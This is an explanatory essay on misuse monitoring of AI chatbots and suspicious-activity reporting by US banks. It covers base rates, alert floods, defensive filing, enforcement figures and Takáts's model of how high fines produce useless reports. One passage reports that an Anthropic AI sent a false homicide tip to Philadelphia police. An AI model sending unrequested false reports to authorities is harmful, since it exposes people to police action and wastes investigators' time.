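# Alert floods and defensive reporting in misuse monitoring of AI models

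## How monitoring and suspicious-activity reporting work

Misuse monitoring means checking how people use an AI model for signs that someone intends to do harm with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers run automated checks on conversations with their chatbots, and staff read some of what the checks flag. The developers also close accounts and sometimes report users to the police. Banks have monitored payments in much the same way for far longer. Laws against money laundering (disguising criminal proceeds as lawful income) require banks to monitor their customers' transactions and send the authorities a confidential report when something looks wrong. In the United States, this is called a suspicious activity report, or SAR.

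An AI developer might make people less safe by flagging and reporting more, even though doing so would seem to prevent more harm.

Some reports help. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes a man who typed a detailed plan to murder his ex-girlfriend into ChatGPT. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which led to his arrest, and the entry rates the report as having plausibly prevented harm. Other cases are harder to judge. In September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Anthropic's chatbot Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic contacted the authorities, and police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) use her case in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* to illustrate the risk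 that police will investigate people who wrote something alarming to a machine but made no preparations to act on it.

Neither case establishes what happens when a developer reports more. If a flood of reports does damage, much of it will be in cases that never make the news, such as when a report of a real threat waits behind thousands of reports about harmless activity.

### From scan to report

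Monitoring at banks and AI developers follows the same steps: an automated scan, an alert, a human review, action on the account, a report, and the recipient's handling of that report. An error at any step harms someone, often someone other than the firm.

In the scan, a bank's software compares transactions with fixed rules or with the customer's past behaviour. An AI developer uses a misuse classifier, a model that scores prompts, outputs or whole conversations for likely harmful use. If a dangerous case scores low at this stage, probably nobody later in the chain will see it, and the victim will bear the harm from that error.

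When a score crosses a threshold, the system raises an alert, a flag for closer review. Someone has to choose the threshold, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) sets out formally that making a monitor flag more readily can never lower its risk of a false alarm. An alert is not yet a suspicion. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the US bank examiners' manual on the Bank Secrecy Act, says that the 30 days a bank normally has to file a report do not start when software highlights a transaction, because an inheritance or a house sale can look as unusual as illicit money. The firm has to pay staff to review false alerts, and people whose cases are later in the queue wait longer.

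A person then reviews the alert. At a bank, an officer checks it against what the bank knows about the customer, and dismisses it or takes it further. At an AI developer, the reviewer reads what the user wrote, so the user loses some privacy even if the alert is false and the reviewer closes the case in ten seconds. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses an alert, the harm again falls on the victim.

The firm can also act on the account. FFIEC expects banks to have criteria for closing accounts that keep generating reports, though police may ask a bank in writing to keep one open so they can keep watching it. AI developers ban users, mostly without telling any authority, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) promises them an appeal. A wrongly banned user loses the service, and banning without reporting may leave a user who was rightly banned free to carry on planning somewhere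 else.

A bank must file a report if it suspects certain crimes above set amounts. It does not have to confirm the crime, since investigating is the job of the police, and it must not tell the customer. An AI developer that tells police about a threatening user usually does so without being asked, which is called a referral. US law allows such referrals in emergencies but does not require them. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six US developers and found none that promised to tell users about a referral afterwards. So in both systems, the person best placed to correct a mistaken report may not know about it.

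In the last step, police decide what to do with the report. They may open a case, file the report away or visit someone's home. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, cites an armed police call-out in Strasbourg as one example of the stakes. A wrong report exposes its subject to an investigation or worse, and it takes police time away from other cases. The firm that set the threshold learns little about these outcomes. Banks generally receive little feedback on the reports they file, and Christakis finds that the criteria, volumes and error rates of chatbot referrals are almost entirely hidden from the public.

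### Why most alerts about rare harms are false

A false positive is an alert or report about something harmless. A false negative is a harmful case that nobody flagged or reported. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that are harmful, and precision is the share of alerts or reports that are correct. People often confuse the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that the system flags) with the share of alerts that are false. The two can differ greatly.

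In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Even with error rates this low, reviewers receive 95 real cases mixed in with about 100,000 false ones, because 0.1% of nearly 100 million is about 100,000. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous, is roughly 0.1%.

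In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches (its recall) and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When harm is much rarer than false flags, the share of alerts that are real is close to *rb*/*f*. Raising recall from 95% to 100% barely changes it. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate in the example would have to fall from about one in a thousand to about one in a million.

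Real classifiers show the same gap between test scores and precision in use. In a study commissioned by an IT company, Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial text-safety service on 2,332 synthetic cases, about half of them harmful. On English messages about social engineering, where someone tricks a person into handing over money or access, the service caught 92.5% of the harmful cases and flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. On the test set, 95.7% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of messages were harmful, about 18% of its flags would be correct at the same detection and false-positive rates. For bullying and the recruitment of money mules (people who move criminal money through their own accounts), the figure would be about 35%. In three other categories, the service flagged no harmless English messages, but each category had fewer than 120 of them, so the false-positive rate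 could still be 3%, which would lower precision to about 20%. Even the 1% assumption is generous, since it is ten thousand times the base rate in the invented example.

Developers who know about base rates can still be surprised by how many false positives a detector produces. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse tools already present on a computer. When its developers ran it on live commands from numerous clients, they got far more false positives than they had expected, and traced the excess to the low base rate of attacks. In banking, over 98% of alarms can be false, according to a figure cited in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023).

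Suppose the reviewers in the invented example can properly read 20,000 alerts a day and take them in no particular order. They read a fifth of the alerts and find about 19 of the 95 real cases. After a public failure, the developer makes the classifier more sensitive. It now catches 99 of the 100 dangerous conversations but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The reviewers face about 500,000 alerts a day, read 4% of them, and find about 4 real cases instead of 19. This is an alert flood, which means there are more alerts than the people who must act on them can usefully examine. Flagging more can therefore make people less safe, at least when review capacity stays fixed. Real teams can hire more reviewers and read the highest-scoring alerts first. Sorting by score helps a good deal if real cases score higher than false alerts, but hardly at all if the false alerts are convincing enough to score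 as high.

What counts as a false alert may also depend on the monitor's purpose. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that monitors flag a large share of users whose harmful request the AI model was about to decline anyway. These alerts are needless if the monitor is meant to stop the model from helping, but they may be right if it is meant to find dangerous people, since a user who was refused may still have meant harm.

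### What a second check adds

The usual remedy is to check the alerts again. Suppose a second check in the invented example keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones. About 86 true alerts and 1,000 false ones remain, and precision rises from 0.1% to nearly 8%. People can handle about a thousand cases a day, but the system now misses 14 or 15 dangerous conversations instead of 5.

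The weak point is the assumption that the second check wrongly passes only 1% of the harmless conversations that already fooled the classifier. These conversations are not a random sample. They include thrillers with realistic villains, furious messages about an ex, and questions about last week's shooting. A check that wrongly passes 1% of ordinary chats may pass far more of these. Suppose one in ten of the classifier's false alerts looks so much like real misuse that the second check always passes it, while the rest still get through at 1%. Then about 10,900 false alerts survive and precision is back under 1%.

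| Invented example | Dangerous | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| After a second check that removes 99% of false alerts | about 86 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| The same, if one false alert in ten fools both checks | about 86 | about 10,900 | 0.8% |

There is some evidence that false positives cluster in this way. In Tuzhykov's test, they fell almost entirely on harmless messages that closely resembled harmful ones. The service flagged 5.8% of messages that copied a harmful one with the harmful element removed, 1.3% of legitimate messages on the same topic, and none of the 358 other harmless texts. Rerunning the service would have been a poor second check, because its decisions varied across three runs in only 3.2% of all cases.

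Adding more criteria can mislead in a similar way. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that watches 1,000 attributes of each person, each with a 0.5% chance of an innocent match. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 attributes named in advance is about one in 10<sup>35</sup>. But a system that flags anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000 would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. If the attributes are correlated, the matches also provide fewer independent pieces of evidence than their number suggests.

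A second check helps most when it uses information the first one lacked. If a transaction rule flags an inheritance, a bank officer may see that the customer's mother has just died, which the rule did not take into account. Similarly, a reviewer with the whole conversation may see that a flagged threat belongs to a character in a novel. A second model trained on similar data and given the same text is likely to add less.

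### Honest mistakes and defensive reports

Everyone in the invented example acts in good faith, and there are still about a thousand false alerts for every real one. Monitoring for rare harms produces many false alerts even when nobody is reporting to protect themselves.

A firm's incentives can affect which alerts it decides to pass on. Defensive reporting means reporting mainly to avoid blame or penalty for not reporting, rather than because the case seems useful to the recipient. US banks have reason to do this. Federal law protects a bank from civil liability to the customer when it files a report, and the customer is not supposed to find out. If the bank does not file, an examiner may later review the decision. FFIEC does tell examiners to treat filing as an "inherently subjective judgment" and not to criticise a bank that followed a sound process, unless the failure to file is significant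 or shows bad faith. Bankers seem not to find this very reassuring. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* attributes defensive filing mainly to fear of criticism from examiners, and quotes a US tax investigator on the result: "If everything is important, then nothing is important." According to Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective*, the criteria supervisors use to judge monitoring programmes take no account of what the police do with the reports.

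The two causes need different remedies. A better classifier will not stop a compliance officer from filing a report that the officer believes is worthless, and the classifier in the example would still raise 100,000 false alerts a day if regulators stopped punishing missed reports. The 98% figure for bank alarms is weak evidence of defensive behaviour because it describes alarms before anyone has reviewed them, and the base rate alone could account for it. Better evidence would be cases that a firm reported even though its own staff had reviewed them and thought them harmless. In practice the two causes do reinforce each other, since a firm that fears blame for a missed case has a reason to set its alert threshold low.

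The direction of the pressure is less clear for AI developers than for banks. A developer that has just missed an attacker has a strong reason to report more, while one whose users treat its chatbot as a diary presumably has a commercial reason to report less.

The reports described so far are about users. An incident report is a notice from an AI developer to a regulator about a serious failure or harm, typically one involving the developer's own system. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) describes a similar notice from October 2026, when Anthropic told the Philadelphia police that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to their website. That notice went to the police rather than a regulator, but it also concerned what the company's own model had done. A mistaken report about a user mostly harms the user, whereas a developer that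 reports its own failure gives the authorities evidence against itself, so fear of blame can discourage it from reporting.

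## Suspicious activity reports in the United States

Banks and other financial firms in the United States filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, or about 13,000 a day. Three years earlier they filed 4.3 million. Both numbers come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau that receives the reports and the country's financial intelligence unit, meaning the national body that collects and analyses reports from banks.

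Bankers complain that they file many suspicious activity reports only to protect themselves, and that the police follow up very few. Investigators reply that the reports appear in most of their cases. Both sides have figures, which are compatible because the bankers' figures measure the share of reports that police follow up, while the investigators' measure the share of cases that involve a report.

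### The duty to file

A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of several things, such as that the customer arranged the transaction to evade reporting rules. The bank usually has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. FinCEN (2025) restates these rules in answers to banks' questions and notes that casinos, insurers and securities brokers must also file. The phrase "reason to suspect" makes it hard for banks to be sure they have complied, because a bank that suspected nothing can still break the law by not reporting if the facts it had should have made it suspicious.

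Another ground for filing is that a transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose. In *Testimony of John Court*, Court (2026) told a House subcommittee that this wording makes the bank responsible for finding the lawful purpose, and that it must file if it can't find one. Court is general counsel of the Bank Policy Institute, an advocacy group for banks with more than $100 billion in US assets, so this is the industry's reading. But the wording could still cause a problem if, for example, a hairdresser receives $7,000 from a cousin abroad and never answers the bank's letter asking what it was for. The bank would have no sign of a crime, but it would also have no innocent explanation to record.

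Banks may not tell a customer that they have filed a suspicious activity report, or disclose anything that would reveal that one exists. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators, explains that the ban exists because a leak could warn a suspect, discourage banks from reporting, or endanger the person who filed the report.

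Banks may still discuss the underlying facts with customers. A bank may ask where a customer's money came from, and may say that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud. The regulators wrote the statement partly because banks had asked how much they could tell customers during a fraud investigation. The regulators accept that a customer may infer from such a conversation that a report exists. So the hairdresser has a chance to clear things up before the bank files, if the bank asks, but cannot contest the report afterwards.

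Hardly anyone can penalize a bank for filing a suspicious activity report. Even if a customer found out about the report, a lawsuit would fail because the law protects the bank. Police don't fine banks for reports they find useless.

### What banks fear

Filing too few reports can be extremely expensive for a bank. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiracy to launder money, and agreed to pay about $3 billion to several US authorities. FinCEN lists three penalties totalling over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it from its own action against TD. No US bank has paid a comparable amount for reporting too much, so over-reporting is the safer mistake for a compliance officer. Economists have modelled how fines of this kind raise the number of reports.

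However, TD's failures were far more serious than an honest misjudgement about a customer. According to the Justice Department, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years. In August 2026, FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its second action against the firm. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes US enforcement that quarter as focused on wilful misconduct, particularly by repeat offenders. A bank that reviews an alert carefully and wrongly closes it is therefore unlikely to face a billion-dollar fine.

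Such fines make a careful bank file more, perhaps partly because nobody can tell in advance how a few hundred closed alerts will look if one of the customers turns out to have been laundering money for a drug cartel. The rest of the reason probably has to do with routine examinations, which affect far more banks than prosecutions do.

Court says that examiners expect exhaustive documentation and tolerate no errors, and describes a bank that law enforcement praised for high-impact work while examiners criticised its paperwork on the same activity. The bank is anonymous, so outsiders can't check the story. The more important problem, according to Court, is that examiners are not allowed to learn how the police ultimately use a report. They can notice that a report or signature is missing, but they can't tell when a report was useless, so even a fair-minded examiner would mostly find omissions.

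### How a bank comes to report more

A bank's standard of suspicion can fall gradually without anyone deciding to lower it. *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes how this happens. Regulators and police publish lists of red flags, meaning patterns that may indicate crime. Banks keep adding these to their monitoring systems, across all their customers and products, even where their own data show that a red flag almost never uncovers suspicious activity. When a red flag triggers an alert, an employee looks for an innocent explanation. If the employee cannot fully verify one, the bank files a report.

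The legal test is whether there is reason to suspect the customer, but the last step leads the employee to judge whether anybody can prove that the customer is innocent. People who deal in cash or send money to relatives abroad will often fail this much harder test through no fault of their own. As banks apply it to more red flags, they file more reports on weaker grounds. The Wolfsberg Group accepts the usual term for this, "defensive filing", and says that such a report may remove the bank's regulatory risk but is unlikely to help the police.

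Old reports can then keep the standard low. When a bank replaces its monitoring software, it may feel obliged to show that the new system would catch everything that led to a report under the old one. The Wolfsberg Group describes this as ensuring that no report is "left behind", and blames it for systems that raise too many alerts. The problem matters most for machine learning, since banks often train models on their past reports. Such a model learns to predict what the bank would have reported. If a tenth of those reports were defensive, the model will learn to flag similar customers, and its measured accuracy could improve without the bank catching any more criminals.

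The Wolfsberg Group recommends that banks accept missing some cases they used to report in return for more useful reports overall. Court complains that banks adopting new monitoring technology currently have to run the old system alongside it, which makes this trade harder.

This account comes from banks describing their own behaviour, and they have an interest in blaming their regulators. The rise from 4.3 to 4.8 million reports fits the account but doesn't prove it, because more crime or better detection would also raise the total. The Wolfsberg Group's best figures come from Germany. The German financial intelligence unit received 337,186 reports in 2022 and forwarded 15.3% of them to law enforcement. According to the feedback it got, 95% of the cases that resulted from forwarded reports closed without a prosecution. However, prosecutors drop cases for many reasons, and a report could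 still have given them useful information.

### How many reports the police follow up

The American figures that bankers cite most often come from a 2018 Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 member banks, with assets ranging from about $50 billion to over $500 billion. The institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* summarises the results. In 2017, the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that tracked inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of reports led to one.

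In the survey, 4% of alerts became reports, and the median bank said that 4% of its reports led to a police inquiry. Multiplying the two rates suggests that one alert in 625 led to an inquiry, which is probably the right order of magnitude. The estimate is rough because the median gives a small bank as much weight as a large one and leaves out banks that did not keep count.

The first 4%, like the 98% figure for false bank alarms, is weak evidence about defensive reporting. The second 4% is more relevant because it concerns cases that the bank chose to send on. But counting inquiries to the bank misses some useful reports. The police can read a report in FinCEN's database, learn what they need, and never contact the bank. They might also read it eight years later. The true share of reports that help somebody is therefore probably higher than 4%, but nobody outside the government can say by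 how much.

The 19 banks in the survey spent about $2.4 billion and employed over 14,000 people to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act and related rules. They classed about 2.36 million customers as high-risk. At the median bank, about 6% of these customers were the subject of a report, and the police made inquiries on about 0.3% of them. Court argues that a high-risk label brings so much extra work and enforcement risk that banks often find it infeasible to keep the customer. If that is right, many people who are of no interest to the police lose their accounts because they resemble criminals.

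The time each report takes is disputed. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours. A later survey, Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands*, puts it at 21.41 hours. At the higher figure, 4.8 million reports a year would occupy about 50,000 people full time, and at the lower one fewer than 5,000. The higher figure comes from an interested party and may be too high for a small credit union, where cases are often simpler. Still, two hours seems very little time to read through an account's history, decide whether it is suspicious and write an explanation that a detective can follow.

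### What investigators find in the reports

Figures from law enforcement give a very different impression. According to IRS (2026), the criminal investigation division of the IRS, the US tax authority, searched FinCEN's data in 94% of its cases in fiscal 2025. FinCEN reports that 88.6% of the investigations the division opened that year had at least one filing on the main subject, but only 11.7% originated from a filing. Nine in ten of those investigations came from a suspicious activity report, so such reports started about one in ten of the division's investigations.

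The 88.6% figure covers every kind of filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, including currency transaction reports, which banks must file on any cash transaction above $10,000 whether or not they suspect anything. For suspicious activity reports alone, the IRS figure is nearly 80%.

| Measure | Figure | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Police inquiry to the bank about a suspicious activity report (2017, median of surveyed banks) | 4% | Reports |
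| Filing of any kind on the main subject (IRS, fiscal 2025) | 88.6% | Investigations opened |
| Investigation began from a filing (IRS, fiscal 2025) | 11.7% | Investigations opened |
| Link to a suspicious activity or currency report (FBI complex financial crime, fiscal 2025) | 38.8% | Active investigations |

The first row measures how many reports led to anything, while the others measure how many investigations involved a report. The first figure can therefore be low even when the others are high. Suppose an agency opens 3,000 investigations a year, and 90% of the main subjects have ten reports each. Those 27,000 reports would be about 0.6% of the 4.8 million filed in a year.

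The share of investigations with a filing on the main subject resembles recall, and the share of reports that prove useful resembles precision. Recall alone can't show that a reporting system works well, because banks could reach 100% by filing a report on every adult in the country.

There are other reasons to be careful with the 88.6% figure. A filing on the main subject may have made no difference to the case. People who commit tax fraud often run cash-heavy businesses, but so do many honest people, who will also have filings about them. Measuring how informative the filings are would require comparing suspects with similar people who are not under investigation, and neither FinCEN nor the IRS gives that comparison. Some filings may also result from the investigation, since a bank that receives a subpoena about a customer has good reason to review the account.

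The IRS also reports a 98% conviction rate in cases that used filings. This is limited evidence that the filings are useful, because if nearly nine in ten cases have a filing, the conviction rate for those cases can't be very different from the division's overall rate.

The 11.7% figure understates the reports' value, because a report can be crucial to an investigation that began with something else. For example, an angry business partner may tip off the IRS about hidden income, while only a bank's report shows where the money went. Counting every case that had a filing includes such contributions, but it also includes cases in which the report was irrelevant. The most useful number would be the share of cases that would have failed, or taken much longer, without the reports. Nobody seems to have measured this, and it would be hard to do, since investigators would have to say what they would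 have done otherwise.

Users of the data say it helps. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% of their personnel reported using the banks' filings in investigations. In FinCEN's own survey of about 1,400 users, 91% of those who query the data called it valuable, and 86% said it had been useful in opening a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that its response rate was low enough to limit the usefulness of the results, and people who find the data useless were presumably less likely to respond.

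FinCEN's largest figure, over 63.9 million searches of the data in fiscal 2025, is the weakest evidence. About 2.5 million of these searches went through FinCEN's own search tool, which 464 agencies can use. The other 61.4 million came from certain federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems. Many of those were presumably automatic checks of long lists of names, and a search that finds nothing adds as much to the total as one that produces a decisive lead.

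### The value of a report that nobody reads

The best argument for the system is that it works as an archive, so a report that looks worthless for years can still turn out to be useful. Suppose a bank reports in 2021 that a small company keeps receiving round sums that the bank can't explain, and no one opens the report. In 2025, agents investigating a healthcare fraud search the reports for the name of a suspect's brother-in-law and find that he controls the company. The report shows them an account they didn't know about, at a bank they would not have thought to ask.

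An archive also lets investigators combine reports that mean little separately. Each bank sees only its own part of a customer's affairs, and three banks may each report something that would not justify opening a case on its own. FinCEN gives awards to investigators who make good use of the data. In the 37 successful prosecutions nominated in fiscal 2025, investigators reviewed 16,172 filings from 1,414 institutions, an average of more than 400 filings per case. These are showcase examples, but they are strong evidence that a report can be useful even if nobody acts on it when it arrives. FinCEN also looks for patterns across many reports. Morrison Foerster describes an analysis of 33,904 filings that identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity related to digital-asset investment scams.

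A flood of harmless reports is less of a problem for someone searching an archive than for someone reading reports in order as they arrive. A million extra reports would delay the reader in reaching a real case, but would hardly affect a search for a name unless they happened to concern people with that name. So from the searcher's point of view, a bank that is unsure might as well file a report.

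Searching the archive works for crimes that take years to investigate, but it doesn't help a victim who is attacked before anyone searches for the attacker's name. Police in the United States don't rely on searches alone. The IRS leads or takes part in review teams in 94 federal judicial districts. The teams meet regularly to go through the filings and assign leads to agencies, and they seized assets worth $385.4 million between fiscal 2023 and 2025. They have to separate good reports from bad ones, so a defensive report may be a nuisance to them even if it is harmless to an agent who searches the archive.

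Searching the archive of suspicious activity reports takes investigators little effort, but banks bear the cost of writing the reports, and the people named in them lose some privacy without knowing it. Repeated filings can also mislead. An investigator who finds five reports on the same person may assume there are five separate grounds for suspicion, when one bank misunderstood a regular payment and kept reporting it every few months.

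Keeping so much sensitive information in one place is also dangerous. In November 2026, FinCEN took systems offline after an intruder got into part of its network. Constantin (2026), in *FinCEN hack*, noted that the bureau had not said what the intruder could see. The reports may well have been untouched. Otto (2026), in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*, reported that the filing portal kept working and that FinCEN extended the deadlines for affected firms. But a thief who obtained the archive would have the names of millions of people whom banks found suspicious, most of whom have never had a chance to explain themselves.

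Investigators can get some of what the archive provides without an archive. Under a separate power, FinCEN can ask banks whether they have accounts or transactions for a named person whom investigators reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects to nearly 14,000 institutions and got 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. An agent can find an unknown account this way without any bank having to file a report on the hairdresser. But the agent needs a suspect first, and learns less about what a bank employee found odd. It would be interesting to know how many of the cases in the IRS figures could have relied on such requests instead.

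### Feedback and reform

Banks could more easily file fewer useless reports if they knew which ones were useless, but GAO found in 2019 that they did not regularly get this feedback. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 was supposed to make feedback among banks, regulators and police more routine. Progress has been slow, although the IRS announced a programme in March 2025 to give banks feedback they can act on. The Wolfsberg Group wants financial intelligence units to give each bank feedback on its own reports, such as whether a report went on to the police, because general remarks to the whole industry do not help a bank decide which of its monitoring rules to switch off.

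The government has also tried to make it easier not to file. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators published four answers to common questions. According to one, a transaction close to the $10,000 threshold for currency reports does not require a suspicious activity report unless the bank has reason to suspect evasion. Two others deal with repeat reports on the same customer. In 2000, FinCEN had suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and people came to treat this as a requirement to review the customer again after each report. FinCEN now says that no separate review is necessary.

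Under the fourth answer, a bank does not have to write down its reasons for not filing. If it chooses to, a short statement will usually do. LexBlog quotes a Treasury under secretary, John Hurley, who acknowledged the industry's complaint about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation" behind such decisions. The change removes an incentive to file needlessly, because an employee who had to write a long justification to close a case might well have found it safer, and hardly more work, to file a report. But if a customer whom the bank decided not to report turns out to be a criminal, written reasons show whether the employee overlooked something or made a reasonable call on the evidence. Without them, the bank loses a way to learn from its false negatives and perhaps also the best defence of its decision.

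It is too early to say whether the answers have reduced defensive filing. They appeared nine days after fiscal 2025 ended, too late to affect that year's 4.8 million reports. They state that they do not change any legal requirement or create new expectations for examiners. Court welcomes them but wants FinCEN to turn them into a binding rule, evidently because banks are not sure that examiners will follow them. Banks have some reason to worry, since the history of the 90-day suggestion shows that the formal status of guidance may matter little in an examination.

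In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader reform that would rewrite the requirements for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. The proposal replaces one from 2024. As Greenberg Traurig (2026) explain, it distinguishes between setting up a proper programme and carrying it out well, and directs supervisors to put effectiveness ahead of technical compliance. Banks could spend more effort on high-risk customers and less on the rest. Federal banking regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions against a bank, according to FinCEN's (2026) summary of the changes. FinCEN works with the police who use the reports, so it may know whether a bank that an examiner wants to punish has been sending in valuable information.

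The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, under which supervisors would focus more on "significant or systemic" failures and less on isolated or technical ones. The proposals were not in force when Morrison Foerster reviewed them in late October 2026, and no final rule appears to have followed in November.

If the rules become final, a bank should have less to fear from wrongly closing a single alert. Whether it files fewer defensive reports will depend a good deal on how examiners judge effectiveness. Court would like examiners to give credit for reports that contribute to important investigations, but they can't do that while they are barred from knowing how the police use the reports. When FinCEN's systems were down in November, four regulators promised in a formal statement not to punish affected banks for reports that the disruption had made late, according to Newsroom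 America's *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting Failures* (2026).

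## Takáts's model of how fines produce too many reports

If fines for missed money laundering are high enough, banks' reports can become no more useful to the police than no reports at all. Takáts (2006) derived this result in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* from a formal model of a bank and a government. The title refers to the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when the wolf did. The International Monetary Fund published a later version of the paper (Takats, 2007), and the journal article is Takáts (2011).

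### What the bank knows and the government doesn't

The model has one money transfer, which is either legitimate or money laundering. Events happen in this order:

1. Chance decides whether the transfer is laundering. The probability that it is, α, is below one half.
2. The bank decides whether to monitor the transfer, at a cost of *m*. If it does, it sees a signal, high or low, which is correct with probability δ (more than one half).
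3. The bank decides whether to file a report, at a cost of *c*. A bank that did not monitor has nothing to put in a report, so it cannot file one.
4. The government sees whether there is a report and chooses how hard to investigate. Its effort, *I*, is the probability that it discovers the truth, and costs *kI*², where *k* measures how expensive investigations are.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine, *F*.

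Each successful prosecution is worth ρ*h* to the government, where *h* is the harm that laundering does and ρ is the share of that harm that a prosecution prevents. The bank gets none of this benefit, so without a fine it would have no reason to monitor.

The government cannot see the bank's signal. The bank can only report or not report, a simplification Takáts justifies by arguing that most of what a bank knows about a customer will not fit into a short form. No one can reconstruct the bank's suspicion years later either, so the government cannot punish a bank for reporting something it thought harmless. It can punish the bank only for failing to report laundering.

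The bank's signal tells it how likely laundering is. By Bayes' rule, the probability is

β<sub>1</sub> = αδ / [αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)] after a high signal, and

β<sub>0</sub> = α(1 − δ) / [α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ] after a low one.

If the bank reports only high signals, the government can infer the signal from whether there is a report. It then chooses the effort that maximises β*I*ρ*h* − *kI*², which is

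*I* = βρ*h* / 2*k*.

So the government investigates reported transfers harder than unreported ones. But if the bank reports every transfer, the probability that a reported transfer is laundering is α, the same probability the government assigned before the bank looked at anything.

### Why higher fines help at first and then do harm

A bank that thinks a transfer is laundering with probability β will report it if

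β × *I*<sub>0</sub> × *F* > *c*,

where *I*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that the government discovers laundering the bank did not report. The left side is the fine the bank can expect if it stays silent.

This invented example is simpler than Takáts's model. Suppose a report costs the bank $500 and unreported laundering has a 10% chance of being discovered. With a $1 million fine, the bank reports any transaction it considers more than 0.5% likely to be laundering, because at 0.5% the expected fine (0.5% × 10% × $1 million) equals the $500 cost of a report. With a $10 million fine, it reports anything above 0.05%.

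Suppose the bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and its signal is right 90% of the time. It gets a high signal on 90 of the laundering transfers and 990 of the honest ones, so 8.3% of the transfers with a high signal are laundering. The other 8,920 transfers give a low signal, and 10 of them, or 0.11%, are laundering. The police have time to investigate 600 transfers. They pick them at random from the reports, or from all transfers if there are no reports.

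| Fine (invented example) | Bank reports if suspicion exceeds | Reports | Share of reports that are laundering | Laundering found in 600 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 10% | 0 | none filed | 6 |
| $1 million | 0.5% | 1,080 | 8.3% | 50 |
| $10 million | 0.05% | 10,000 | 1% | 6 |

If the fine is $50,000, the bank reports nothing, because a report costs $500 and the expected fine for not reporting is only $417 even after a high signal. At $1 million, the expected fine is $8,333 after a high signal and $112 after a low one, so the bank reports only the transfers with a high signal. At $10 million, the expected fine is $1,121 even after a low signal, so the bank reports every transfer. The bank still knows which 1,080 transfers had a high signal, but the police can no longer tell from its reports.

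Takáts calls this rise and fall the information Laffer curve, after the curve in tax economics along which revenue first rises with the tax rate and then falls. The fines that produce selective reports lie between two limits:

*F*<sub>min</sub> = (*pc* + *m*) / (αδ*I*<sub>0</sub>) and *F*<sub>max</sub> = *c* / (β<sub>0</sub>*I*<sub>0</sub>),

where *p* is the chance of a high signal. With a fine below the lower limit, the bank would rather risk the fine than pay for monitoring. Above the upper limit, it reports low signals too. If monitoring costs $5 per transfer in the example, the limits are about $66,000 and $4.5 million.

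A suitable fine exists only if monitoring is cheap enough relative to reporting:

*m* ≤ *c*(1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ).

If reports cost the bank too little to file, any fine large enough to make it check its transfers is also large enough to make it report all of them. A higher filing cost therefore helps by discouraging the bank from reporting transfers when it has little suspicion.

Society is worse off with an excessive fine than with no fine. The police get no useful information in either case, but with the excessive fine the bank also spends *m* + *c* on every transfer.

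Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because a government more worried about laundering investigates more, including transfers that nobody reported. If *I*<sub>0</sub> doubles, the bank's expected fine doubles and both limits halve. A government that both raises fines and investigates more therefore pushes banks towards over-reporting in two ways. Takáts thinks the United States may have made this mistake with the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks.

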